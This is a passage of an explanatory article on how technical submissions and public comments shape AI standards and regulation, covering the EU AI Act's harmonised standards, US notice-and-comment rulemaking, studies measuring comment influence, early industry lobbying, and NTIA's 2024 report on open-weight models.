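# When technical input changes AI standards and regulation

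## How a technical submission reaches a standard or a rule

Governments and standards bodies publish documents that set out how companies should build, test and document AI systems. Only some of these documents are legally binding. The people who write them rely partly on technical submissions, which are evidence (such as measurements or accounts of failures), analysis or proposed wording sent in from outside the drafting body. Submissions come from companies, trade associations, universities, charities and individual researchers. What a submission can achieve depends on the kind of document it addresses and how far the drafting has gone.

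### The documents and their legal force

A law is a text that a legislature has passed, such as an act of the US Congress or the EU's 2024 AI Act, which the EU amended in 2026. (The EU calls the AI Act a "regulation", a word Americans mostly use for agency rules.) Laws on AI tend to contain little technical detail. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the remaining risk "acceptable" but does not specify how to determine whether it is.

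An agency rule fills in such detail, and companies are legally required to follow it. In the United States, Congress gives an agency power over some field, and the agency may issue rules within that power. It normally does so through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule. A court can strike down the rule if the agency exceeded its authority or skipped the procedure.

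Guidance is weaker than a rule. An agency may use it to explain how it interprets an existing rule, but not to impose new requirements, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency within the US Department of Commerce, writes a different kind of guidance, which gives technical advice on managing AI risk to any organisation that wants it. A company can ignore NIST's advice without breaking the law, though a customer or a later statute may require the company to follow it.

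Technical standards come from committees outside government. ISO and IEC write them for the world, and CEN and CENELEC write them for Europe. The members of all four are national organisations, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI is SC 42, and its European counterpart is JTC 21. Standards use "shall" to state requirements, but these bind only companies that choose to follow the standard or are required to by a contract or law.

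A code of practice under the AI Act is a voluntary document that helps companies meet particular duties in the Act. The best-known one covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has endorsed that code and describes it as a practical tool much like a standard, but the code lacks one legal advantage that only certain European standards carry.

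### Presumption of conformity

The European Commission sends the European standards bodies a formal order, called a standardisation request, that sets out what the standards must cover. A standard written in response is called a harmonised standard. After it is published, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, stress that the legal effect comes from the citation, not from the standard itself.

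A firm that sells software for screening job applicants, a use the AI Act treats as high-risk, may ignore every standard and work from the legal text alone (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2025). But it then has to persuade an inspector that its reading of "acceptable" risk is right and that its methods satisfy it. If the firm follows a cited standard, the authority has to show instead that the product falls short. The firm must still comply with the Act, but it has a known target and a much better position in a dispute, so many firms will probably treat the voluntary standard as the normal way to comply.

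Under *Article 40* of the EU AI Act, the presumption of conformity applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement, so a firm that follows a standard on data quality is not thereby presumed to meet its duties on human oversight. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says that a document containing only recommendations cannot support the presumption. International standards do not create it automatically either. ISO and IEC already had a standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the AI Act and asked for a new European one.

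The new standard, EN 18286, was published before it had legal effect. It covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, but the citation took effect on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert recorded. Between those dates, a company could follow the standard in full without gaining any presumption of conformity. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reported that the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, and in August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

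### The common sequence of stages

Standards bodies' procedures differ considerably, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds six stages in all of them: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and maintenance. Two changes make the list applicable to government agencies and more useful to outsiders. Comments inside the committee or agency should be a separate stage, because far fewer people can make them than can answer a public consultation. Approval and publication can be combined, because little happens between them except error correction.

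A body first decides what the document will cover, and a small group writes a draft. Members of the committee, or other parts of government, comment on the draft, and then the public comments. Someone with authority approves a final text, and the body reopens it some years later. The table lists the local name of each stage, who may submit material, and who decides.

| Stage | Body | Local name | Who may submit | Who decides |
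|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | US agency | Petition; advance notice of proposed rulemaking | Anyone | The agency, within its statute |
| Scope | NIST | Request for information (RFI) | Anyone | NIST |
| Scope | ISO and IEC | New work item proposal | National standards bodies, committees, some liaison organisations | National bodies on the committee |
| Scope | CEN and CENELEC | Standardisation request; new work proposal | Anyone in principle; in practice mostly national bodies and the Commission | The Commission for the request; the standards bodies for each project |
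| First draft | US agency | Drafting of the proposed rule | People the agency consults | The agency |
| First draft | NIST | Drafting | RFI respondents, workshop participants | NIST staff |
| First draft | ISO and IEC | Working draft | Nominated experts, liaison organisations | Working group, by consensus |
| First draft | CEN and CENELEC | Working draft | Nominated experts, liaison and Annex III organisations | Working group, by consensus |
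| Internal comment | US agency | White House review | Mainly other agencies | White House office and the agency |
| Internal comment | NIST | Internal review | Government staff | NIST |
| Internal comment | ISO and IEC | Committee draft | National bodies, liaison organisations | Committee chair, who judges consensus |
| Internal comment | CEN and CENELEC | Committee review | National bodies, observers | Technical committee |
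| Public comment | US agency | Notice of proposed rulemaking | Anyone | The agency |
| Public comment | NIST | Public draft | Anyone | NIST |
| Public comment | ISO and IEC | Enquiry draft | Anyone whose national body takes up the comment | National bodies vote; the working group handles comments |
| Public comment | CEN and CENELEC | Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body | National bodies vote; the working group handles comments |
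| Approval | US agency | Final rule | Nobody by right | The agency, after White House review |
| Approval | NIST | Final publication | Nobody by right | NIST |
| Approval | ISO and IEC | Final draft International Standard | National bodies; technical points wait for the next revision | National bodies |
| Approval | CEN and CENELEC | Formal vote, then citation | National bodies, minor edits only | National bodies; the Commission for citation |
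| Revision | US agency | Amendment or repeal | Anyone, by petition | The agency, after new notice and comment |
| Revision | NIST | Revised version | Anyone | NIST |
| Revision | ISO and IEC | Periodic review | National bodies | The committee |
| Revision | CEN and CENELEC | Review within five years | National bodies | Technical committee |

Liaison organisations may attend a standards committee and comment but cannot vote. The Annex III organisations are four EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers.

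Real projects depart from this order. The White House office that reviews significant US rules does so both before the proposal and before the final rule, and each review usually takes up to 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Three US federal agencies must convene panels to hear from small firms before proposing a rule with a major effect on them, according to the *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs* (2024) from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy. An ISO or IEC committee can skip the committee draft. A CENELEC committee can skip the formal vote if the enquiry has gone well and the committee has accepted no technical changes. A US agency with a good enough reason for haste can put a rule into force first and take comments afterwards.

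The table also uses "public comment" for two processes. In the United States, anyone can send a comment directly to the agency, usually within 30 to 60 days. In European standardisation, anyone with an interest can comment too, but CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* explains that the national members gather these views and submit a national position. Someone commenting from Lyon therefore has to convince the committee at AFNOR, the French member, before JTC 21 has reason to consider the comment.

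### One submission, followed through the table

In an invented example, a researcher at a small institute has built a test for robustness, which is roughly a system's ability to keep working when its inputs contain errors or its surroundings change. The test takes 500 ordinary inputs, makes 20 altered copies of each (typing mistakes, reworded questions, missing fields) and records how far the system's accuracy falls. The researcher wants developers to be required to run a similar test.

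While a body is still settling the scope, the problem the test reveals matters more than the test itself. The researcher could petition a US agency, or answer an advance notice, with data showing that systems which score well on clean inputs fail on messy ones. According to the Office of the Federal Register, new data on an existing issue can lead an agency to start a rule. The researcher could also send the data to NIST in response to an RFI, a public call for evidence issued before any draft exists. A lone researcher cannot propose a project at ISO or IEC and would need a national body or a suitable liaison organisation to do it. In Europe, the Commission has already requested standards on ten subjects, including robustness, so part of this argument is settled there.

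Once drafting begins, the researcher's method matters more, and so does access to the working group. Experts in JTC 21's working groups are not allowed to reveal the contents of working drafts, so an outsider can hardly propose wording that fits. The researcher could join a national committee, typically for a fee, and ask it to nominate them as an expert. ISO describes the members of its working groups as independent experts, not national delegates, so in principle a group should consider a good test regardless of who proposes it.

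The test would probably have to change before it could enter a standard. Independent laboratories must be able to run it and get similar results, but AI systems can give different answers to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards treat reproducibility as stability of the measured properties, reported with confidence intervals and the variation between runs. They also want general standards to leave out pass marks, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be disastrous in diagnosis. If the researcher's draft caps the fall in accuracy at five percentage points, that cap belongs in a standard for one sector. JRC similarly doubts that a standard can prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, and expects criteria for choosing measures and conditions for testing them. The standard could still oblige the provider to test on altered inputs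 and report the loss of accuracy with its uncertainty, with the researcher's set of alterations as one acceptable method.

At the committee draft stage, a national body or liaison organisation can still submit a researcher's proposed requirement for robustness testing as a comment. At the public stage, the researcher can submit it without a committee seat, directly in the United States and through a national body elsewhere. By then, the existing draft limits what can be added. A US agency could add the requirement to its final rule as a "logical outgrowth" of its proposal if the proposal already discussed robustness testing. Otherwise, a major addition could force the agency to publish a supplemental proposal and take comments again.

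After that, a comment has little chance of changing the text. Under the ISO/IEC (2026) procedures for committees, a comment on the final draft is recorded as "noted for future consideration". A US agency may read a late comment but generally has no legal duty to. The researcher's next real chance is the revision, perhaps several years later. By then the test may have a record of use or may be obsolete.

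### What counts as changing the outcome

A submission changes the outcome when it causes the final text to require something different from what it would otherwise have required. Comparing the verbs in the draft and final texts is a good way to find such changes. In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a draft says "the provider should test on altered inputs" and the published standard says "shall", the outcome has changed. A new threshold also counts, as does a definition that brings more systems under the rule or excludes some. Removing a requirement counts as much as adding one, so a company that gets a testing duty deleted has also changed the outcome. Guidance is voluntary, so there "requires" means what an organisation that has decided to follow it is expected to do.

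A standard or rule can cite a researcher's paper without changing any of its requirements in response. Acknowledgements, workshop seats and meetings with officials likewise show only that the researcher had access. Even a written reply is weak evidence of influence, since ISO/IEC require committees to respond to every comment they receive, and a US agency must answer the major criticisms of its proposal whether or not it changes the text.

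A submission may also change the outcome by leading a committee to keep a requirement that some members wanted to remove. The final text then requires more than it would have without the submission, but comparing published drafts will not reveal this because the wording stays the same.

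## How to tell whether a submission changed the text

Nobody can observe what the drafters would have written without a particular submission, so researchers have to infer its influence. Most study US rulemaking, because agencies there publish the proposal, the comments and the final rule. They compare drafts, code requests by hand, match texts with software, read the citations in final documents and interview officials.

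### Comparing drafts

The largest published comparison of wording in proposed and final US rules is Andrew Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (2026), which covers 954 pairs of rules from 2016 to 2026. The study counts obligations, meaning sentences that tell someone what they must, must not or may do, such as "the operator must inspect the equipment". Rule-based software split each sentence into the actor, the modal verb (such as "must"), the action and the object. It then searched the final rule for each proposed obligation.

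About 32% of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. Roughly 13,700 were dropped, about 2,050 reappeared in modified form, and the final rules contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposal. The survival rate ranged from about 19% at the Department of the Interior to 57% at the Treasury. Only 0.6% of the surviving obligations changed force, for instance from "must" to "may", so a reader who compared only the verbs would miss nearly all the change in these rules. Leahey concludes that rulemaking works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing, because agencies propose many obligations and discard most of them.

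These figures measure change, not influence, because Leahey compared only the text of the rules and did not look at the comments. An agency may have dropped an obligation because of a comment, a White House review, fear of litigation or second thoughts among its staff. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, did examine the comments, for 36 rulemakings at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Commenters had addressed only 5.6% of the 12,243 proposed obligations, and most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

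Leahey acknowledges that the method may also overstate removal. Suppose an agency proposes that "the operator must inspect the equipment every month" and finally writes that "a licence holder shall arrange monthly inspections". The duty is much the same, but software that matches wording may count one obligation as removed and another as new. If each of the 6,700 new obligations were a rewrite of a different removed one, the true count would be about 7,000 removed and 8,750 modified, and the process would look more like editing. Leahey doubts that rewording explains the pattern, because the software can still match obligations after a good deal of rewording.

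Studies that match text by meaning disagree about how much is removed. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare proposals with final rules in nearly 7,000 rulemakings and found that 57% of proposed provisions survived. Removals still outnumbered modifications by more than five to one, which supports Leahey's picture of a filter. Fan and Yao classed only 1.6% of obligations as dropped and 27.4% as substantively modified. But they studied a single agency, and their software accepted even a loosely similar sentence in the final rule as a match, which probably hid some removals. All three studies show that US proposals change a great deal, but they do not settle how much of that change is removal.

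Software can also miss a real change. If "every 30 days" becomes "every 90 days", the wording hardly changes but the duty becomes much lighter. Fan and Yao checked for this by reading 150 pairs of obligations themselves and asking whether a company would have to behave differently. Their software had labelled 58 heavily commented obligations as merely edited. After their corrections, only 15 kept that label.

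To tell whether a submission changed the text, a reader needs the earlier draft. In Europe the working drafts of AI standards are confidential, so an outsider can usually compare only the public enquiry draft with the published standard.

### Linking a comment to a change

A researcher who codes by hand reads each comment, lists what it asked for and marks whether the final text grants it. Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* does this for a random sample of US rules, recording whether each coalition of groups got the outcome it wanted. It calls getting that outcome "lobbying success" and distinguishes it from influence, which would mean that the coalition caused the outcome. A careful reader can recognise a request that the agency granted in different words or only in part. But the work is slow. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023) codes 300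 comments on 30 financial rules to find out how commenters try to persuade regulators, whereas the collection that Spangher and colleagues assembled holds 42.3 million.

Software can check large numbers of comments. Earlier studies counted the words that a comment and a rule had in common. *Tracing Influence at Scale* (Xing, Hackinen and Carenini, 2023) describes this as a noisy measure of influence that is hard to verify. Two documents about pipeline safety will share plenty of words whether or not one influenced the other. Spangher and colleagues instead used a language model to judge whether the agency had taken up a comment's wording. The model found that it had for 10.8% of comments on provisions that the agency modified and 26% of comments on provisions that it added. When people checked a sample, they upheld 80% of the model's findings of direct uptake. Both uptake rates leave out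 comments on provisions that the agency kept unchanged or removed, so they are not success rates for commenting in general.

An agency's citations don't reliably show which comments changed a rule. Agencies sometimes name influential letters in a final rule, but Libgober and Rashin mention an old suspicion that they do this for appearances. Fan and Yao report that Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found no responsive change in the text for about two-thirds of comment citations. Xing and colleagues point out that agencies need not say which comment they are answering, so a missing citation also proves little. In a 2017 proceeding on internet regulation, the Federal Communications Commission cited individual comments by number, which is unusual, yet Spangher and colleagues found about nine times more responses than those citations revealed.

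The methods are more convincing together. Spangher and colleagues found a comment's wording in the rule 74% of the time when the agency said it agreed with the comment, but only 2.6% of the time when it disagreed. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone seldom produces a match.

Interviews can uncover causes that no document records. In the early 2000s the Federal Trade Commission proposed its "Do Not Call" rule against unwanted telemarketing, and officials expected the industry's allies in Congress to block it. Thousands of supportive comments arrived, and officials told Judge-Lord in 2018 that the comments had "scared off" those members of Congress. Comparing drafts would not show this effect, because the comments helped the rule survive without needing to change its wording.

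But those officials were recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and drafters can have reasons to give slanted accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, replied to several public campaigns that it had to base its decision on the facts and law in the record. Officials who had given way to public pressure would therefore have a legal reason not to say so. Others may credit a comment out of courtesy, or to show that they listened.

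### Why a granted request may not be influence

Several groups often ask for the same thing. In Spangher and colleagues' data, provisions that received any comments received a median of two and an average of 7.8. If a company, a trade association and a research institute all request a longer deadline and get it, each can claim credit, though the agency might have acted on any one of the three letters. This is partly why Judge-Lord counts results by coalition. The institute has a stronger claim if the final rule relies on something only it supplied, such as a measurement.

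The agency may also have planned the change before reading the comments. For example, its engineers might notice and correct a faulty test method the week after publishing the proposal, while a dozen comments arrive pointing out the same fault. To outsiders, it would look as if the comments had persuaded the agency. Dated internal drafts could show whether they did, but outsiders seldom have them.

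Strategic proposals are harder to deal with. An agency that wants a limit of 10 may propose 5, expecting to raise it. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* cites a 2007 paper in which Shapiro noted that agencies may "over-propose" in this way to appear responsive. It adds that they may look for concessions that leave the core of a rule intact. In either case, the distance between the proposal and the final rule exaggerates what commenters achieved.

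The comments may still have had an effect. *Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy?* (Potter, 2013) models an agency that writes its proposal to suit Congress and the president, then uses interest groups' reactions to win concessions from both. Such an agency may have wanted the final version from the start but needed the comments to get it. Whether a comment mattered depends on what the agency would have done if nobody had objected. If it would have kept the limit at 5, the objections changed the outcome even though they persuaded nobody inside the agency.

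Groups also choose where to comment, so a high success rate may reflect their skill at picking targets as much as their power to persuade. If they knew exactly what an agency would concede and commented only when they expected to gain, nearly every request would succeed. Judge-Lord argues that businesses tend to organise public campaigns only when these are likely to help, while public interest groups also run them for other reasons, such as recruiting members. Business campaigns could therefore succeed more often because businesses are more selective about when to run them, a difficulty Judge-Lord acknowledges in the concluding chapter.

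All these errors make influence look larger than it is. Influence that kept something out of a draft is instead undercounted, because it leaves no trace in any published text. According to *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure* (2016), contacts between agencies and interested parties before a proposal are rarely public, yet this is when an agency settles which options it will consider. A company that talks officials out of a testing duty at that point will seem to have changed nothing. One way around this is to estimate what firms gained from lobbying without using the text, as Libgober (2020) did in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* by looking at share prices in the hours after a rule's announcement. This method can detect a benefit that the wording doesn't show, but it works only for firms with traded shares and does not identify the request that produced the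 benefit.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose outside groups ask an agency to make 40 optional tests compulsory in proposed rules on AI testing. The agency does so for 18 of them, or 45%. A researcher then lists 100 similar optional tests that nobody asked the agency to change, and finds that it made 30 of those compulsory too.

At that background rate of 30%, the agency would have made about 12 of the 40 requested changes anyway. The requests might account for the other six, though nobody could say which six. Even that is uncertain with so few cases, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap of 15 percentage points runs from about −3 to 33 points.

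The researcher next separates the tests on which the agency had said in its proposal that it was undecided.

| | Requested changes made | Similar unrequested changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Agency had said it was undecided | 16 of 32 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Agency had not said so | 2 of 8 (25%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Total | 18 of 40 (45%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Within each row the gap disappears. The groups did better overall only because they had concentrated on points that were already open.

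Fan and Yao found a milder version of this problem in the EPA's rules. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. When they compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the association was smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The overall difference may simply reflect that heavily commented rules change more.

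### A scale of evidence

For a single submission, the evidence can be ranked by how many rival explanations it leaves open.

| Level | What the evidence shows | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text changed after the comment | Drafts change a great deal anyway |
| 2 | The text changed in the way the comment asked | Other groups asked too, or the drafters had already planned it |
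| 3 | The new text contains a figure, method or phrase that only this submission supplied | The drafters had decided on the substance and borrowed the details |
| 4 | The drafters' written reply accepts this comment and links it to the change | They credited a comment for a change they meant to make |
| 5 | The drafters say this comment was the reason | Faulty memory, courtesy or self-interest; less likely if other participants or dated drafts agree |

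A submission that saved a requirement from deletion cannot show up at levels 1 to 3. The evidence has to come from the drafters, either in an interview or in a written reply that rejects the deletion and cites the submission.

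## Influence before a US agency publishes its proposal

US agencies do much of their work on a rule before the public sees a draft, so outsiders who wait for the published proposal miss much of the process. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that EPA issued between 1994 and 2009. On average, EPA took nearly four years from the first document in its file to publish a proposal, and then about a year and a half to issue the final rule.

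### How a proposal takes shape

A statute often puts a subject on an agency's agenda and sets a deadline, which outsiders can enforce in court. EPA issued 66 of the 90 air-toxics rules under court orders that followed lawsuits over missed deadlines. Wagner and colleagues believe that public interest groups brought most or all of these suits. Accidents and petitions can also start a rule. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reconsidered its concrete standards after two major construction projects collapsed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to set aside frequencies for low-power radio after two petitions and 13,000 inquiries from people who wanted to run stations.

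Before proposing a rule, agency staff collect facts, mostly through letters, calls and meetings. They often need information from the companies they are about to regulate. EPA had to base its air-toxics limits on what the cleanest existing plants achieved, and the plants' owners held much of that information. Companies also volunteer material. One corporate official told the political scientist Cary Coglianese that the company had spent nine months turning its own operating practices into a 300-page draft regulation with supporting data. The company delivered the draft before the agency had really begun work, and the official recalled that "it had a tremendous impact."

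An agency can also ask openly for views before it has a draft, by publishing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. OSHA received 48 comments on its notice about concrete, from unions, companies and trade associations. Agencies skip this step for most rules, including most significant ones. The FCC is an exception in practice, because it tends to use its first notices to ask questions. Only about 11% of those it published between 1990 and 2007 contained the text of a proposed rule. Agencies also issue requests for comment, which work like NIST's requests for information and need not lead to a rule.

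Advisory committees give selected outsiders a more formal role. Before the FCC wrote its rules on children's digital television, a presidential advisory committee had examined broadcasters' duties to the public. The committee's work influenced the leading questions in the FCC's first notice, as did a petition from People for Better Television and letters from other groups. Broadcasters later won some concessions, but the final rule mostly gave the advocates what they wanted.

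The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews significant proposals, also meets with outsiders. According to Steven Croley's research, which Wagner and colleagues cite, 56% of its meetings on rules were with industry alone and 10% were with public interest groups alone.

### Why the proposal anchors the final rule

The logical-outgrowth requirement limits how far a final rule can depart from the proposal. A court can strike down a change that the people affected could not reasonably have expected, because they had no fair chance to comment on it.

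A persuasive comment can't justify a change to a rule if the agency's proposal didn't warn other people that the change was possible. The Department of Agriculture once proposed to let a nutrition programme for mothers and young children keep paying for flavoured milk. Some commenters objected to the sugar, and the department removed flavoured milk from the final rule. Chocolate manufacturers sued and won in 1985 because nothing in the proposal had warned them that flavoured milk was at risk. In *Shell Oil v. EPA* (1991), the court held that EPA had given inadequate notice even though commenters had raised the disputed issues.

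Wagner and colleagues suggest that, under the doctrine, an agency runs less legal risk when it deletes a requirement than when it adds one, because a deletion is less likely to surprise anyone. They also point out that an agency may reject a good suggestion and risk a lawsuit rather than accept it and repeat the comment period. A researcher who wants a new testing duty therefore has a better chance if the proposal at least asks about it.

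Agencies also stick to their proposals because they have already put work into them. Libgober traces this in a debit-card rule the Federal Reserve wrote under the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. Congress wanted the fees that banks earn on debit-card payments to be reasonable. The Federal Reserve could have written standards for judging fees across the market, or defined which costs banks may recover and let the card networks set the rates. Its staff chose a fixed cap of 12 cents per transaction.

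Some Federal Reserve governors questioned the cap when they saw the proposal. About 11,000 comments followed, along with congressional hearings and a repeal bill that nearly passed the Senate. The Fed kept the cap, and its main concession was to raise it from 12 cents to about 21 cents. Both figures came from a survey of 131 banks that the staff had carried out before the proposal, in which the median cost was 12 cents and the 80th percentile was 21 cents.

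Several of the detailed alternatives reached the staff in November 2010, after the survey and a month before the proposal. Visa had presented the staff with its own study of what debit cards cost the issuing banks on 5 August, about two weeks after the act became law. The meeting log doesn't show whether this encouraged the staff to build the rule around a cost survey, but they had not yet made that choice when Visa presented its study.

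### Who makes contact early

Wagner and colleagues counted every contact that EPA recorded for the air-toxics rules. Before each proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency, plus 86 exchanges that arose from EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts and public interest groups averaged 0.7, so industry had 120 informal contacts for each one by a public interest group.

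Not all of this contact was lobbying, since EPA needed the data and started more than a third of the informal written exchanges with industry. Wagner and colleagues could not tell what the contacts changed, because they had no earlier draft to compare with the proposal. They could only track changes made after the proposal was published. Industry sent 81% of the formal comments, and 83% of the significant changes that EPA then made weakened the rule. The student coders who classified these changes often disagreed with one another, so the 83% figure should be treated with some caution.

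Public interest groups focused instead on deadline lawsuits. The suits forced EPA to issue rules that might otherwise have come years later, but had little to do with what the rules required. They may even have made the agency more dependent on industry, since staff in a hurry had to get technical information from whoever could supply it fastest.

The 2021 study covers 125 rules from three agency programmes, issued between the early 1980s and 2009. It shows how much the pattern varies.

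| Programme | Rules | Share of recorded participation that came before the proposal | Industry's share of formal comments | Early contacts in the agency's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, chemical testing | 38 | 55% | 89% | Fairly full, under a 1983 policy |
| OSHA, workplace safety and health | 39 | 21% | 66% | Patchy |
| FCC, broadcasting | 48 | 9% | 67% | Probably incomplete; logging rules apply only once a case has a docket number |

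The differences in timing partly reflect record-keeping. US law generally requires agencies to log outside contacts only after they publish a proposal, and EPA recorded more than it had to. OSHA's true share before the proposal could be much higher than 21%.

EPA's testing rules, which made manufacturers test chemicals for toxicity, are the closest of the three to a possible rule on AI testing. EPA in effect negotiated them with the manufacturers, whose staff often knew more about their own chemicals than the agency's toxicologists did. Public interest groups took no part at any stage in 31 of the 38 rules. Yet EPA usually refused when companies requested further changes in their formal comments. It rejected 56% of comments and accepted 24%, and the coders could not classify the rest. Wagner and colleagues offer two explanations that fit equally well. Industry may already have won what mattered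 most, or EPA's scientists may have judged each request on its merits. In one case they studied closely, EPA worked out a test rule with industry, then made it stricter and rejected industry's objections.

OSHA's rule on formaldehyde shows that private access does not always decide the result. While the agency was considering an emergency standard, a senior health official met a lawyer for the industry's trade association every month. Union representatives asked for meetings several times and got no reply. The agency's index of documents mentions none of the industry meetings. OSHA later held public hearings where opposing witnesses could question one another's evidence. Its final rule still rejected several of industry's main scientific arguments, and the agency accepted comments from academics and non-profit groups far more readily than those from companies.

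### What early access is worth

Counting contacts cannot show whether companies benefited from them, so Libgober looked at share prices, using 52 proposed and 37 final rules from the Federal Reserve. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve began publishing logs of its staff's meetings with outsiders, which let Libgober identify the listed companies that had met staff before each proposal. Libgober paired each one with a competitor that had not lobbied on the rule but was similar in size, spending on lobbying and political campaigns, number of lawyers among its leaders, and coverage by financial analysts.

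In the three hours after a proposal appeared, shares in the companies that had met agency staff rose by about half a standard deviation more than usual. Their closest competitors gained about half as much. The difference was worth between $1.5 billion and $5 billion to the companies that had met staff. Libgober ran a similar test on companies that had sent formal comments, using the announcement of the final rule. Their shares did no better than those of their closest competitors.

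This is the best evidence that early meetings give a company something its rivals do not get, but it is not proof. Companies with the most to gain from a rule may be the most likely to ask for a meeting, in ways that size and lobbying budgets don't capture. Libgober accepts that the causal reading is plausible but uncertain. The comparison with comments is weaker still, because investors usually learn more from a proposal than from a final rule, so even a very effective comment might move the share price only slightly.

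Rachel Potter's *Bending the Rules* (2019) argues that agencies also use procedure to control how much pressure they face. An agency can write a proposal in plain language or make it hard to follow, and can consult widely or narrowly. Potter's analysis of thousands of rules found that agencies tend to speed up when the president, Congress and the courts are likely to support a rule, and to slow down when they expect opposition. An agency that fears a hostile Congress might, for example, hold back a nearly finished rule until after an election. On this account, an agency may consult widely before a proposal to build support, or draft it quietly to avoid a fight. Outsiders who see only an agency's published schedule can easily misjudge how much time they have.

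### Does early access amount to capture?

An agency is "captured" when it serves the companies it regulates at the public's expense. The air-toxics study comes closest to finding capture. Wagner and colleagues doubt that EPA protected the public by starting with an excessively strict draft and letting industry bargain it down, because a court examines each objection separately and gives an agency no credit for having already compromised with industry. They also note that environmental groups won five of the six air-toxics cases that reached a judgment, which suggests that at least some of the rules were too lenient. But groups choose which rules to challenge, and six cases are weak evidence about the other 84 rules.

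The 2021 study's findings are more mixed, mainly because companies sometimes want different things. In the FCC's proceedings, broadcasters, satellite firms and cable companies often opposed one another, and public interest groups sometimes had industry allies. Companies also disagreed over the debit-card rule. PayPal and American Express gained when the Federal Reserve decided that the new rules for card networks did not cover them, while Visa and Mastercard had wanted the same treatment for everyone. Libgober's share-price results are therefore at least as consistent with some companies prevailing over others as with an industry prevailing over the public.

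The studies disagree largely because they cover different kinds of rules. Industry's early access is most worrying where companies hold the technical facts, share an interest in a weaker rule and face no organised opponent. All three conditions applied to EPA's chemical tests. The first clearly applies to advanced AI, because developers know far more than anyone else about how they train and test their models. The other two vary by issue, because companies that release their models openly can want quite different rules from companies that sell access to them.

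### The 2024 report on open-weight models

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of releasing the weights of powerful models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, ran the consultation. It published a request for comment in February 2024, allowed 30 days for replies and received more than 300.

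A group of academics led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani had been working on the same problem. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), they argued that governments should look at "marginal risk", the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. If an open model gave a user instructions for a cyberattack, for example, an assessor would first ask how easily the user could have found them elsewhere and how well existing defences would cope, and would count only the additional danger. The paper reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that most of it could not establish how large the marginal risk was.

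NTIA's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, used the same test. It assessed the additional risks and benefits of open weights compared with both closed models and other existing technologies, and cited the academics' paper in its notes. It also reached a similar conclusion, finding too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

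The academics probably helped to shape the report, since its concept and conclusion both match theirs, but a citation does not show that they changed its recommendation. In its request for comment, NTIA had already asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, so part of the comparison predated the formal comments. Some of the same academics had also made the marginal-risk argument in a policy brief in December 2023, so any influence they had on NTIA's approach may have come before the consultation opened. NTIA published no earlier draft that could show whether or when they influenced the report.

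The report was not binding, and President Trump revoked the Biden order behind it in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department under Biden had issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted openly published ones. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration went further than NTIA had and told agencies to encourage open-weight models. It also gave NTIA the job of helping smaller businesses adopt them. The administration justified this mainly by the benefits to innovation and to America's position in the world, so the policy of leaving open weights unrestricted survived the change of government, but on largely different grounds.

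## What public comments change in US rules

Meetings before a proposal favour outsiders the agency's staff already know. Once the agency publishes the proposal, anyone can file a comment. Unlike private letters, some of these comments legally require a written answer from the agency, and a court can throw out the rule if the agency doesn't give one.

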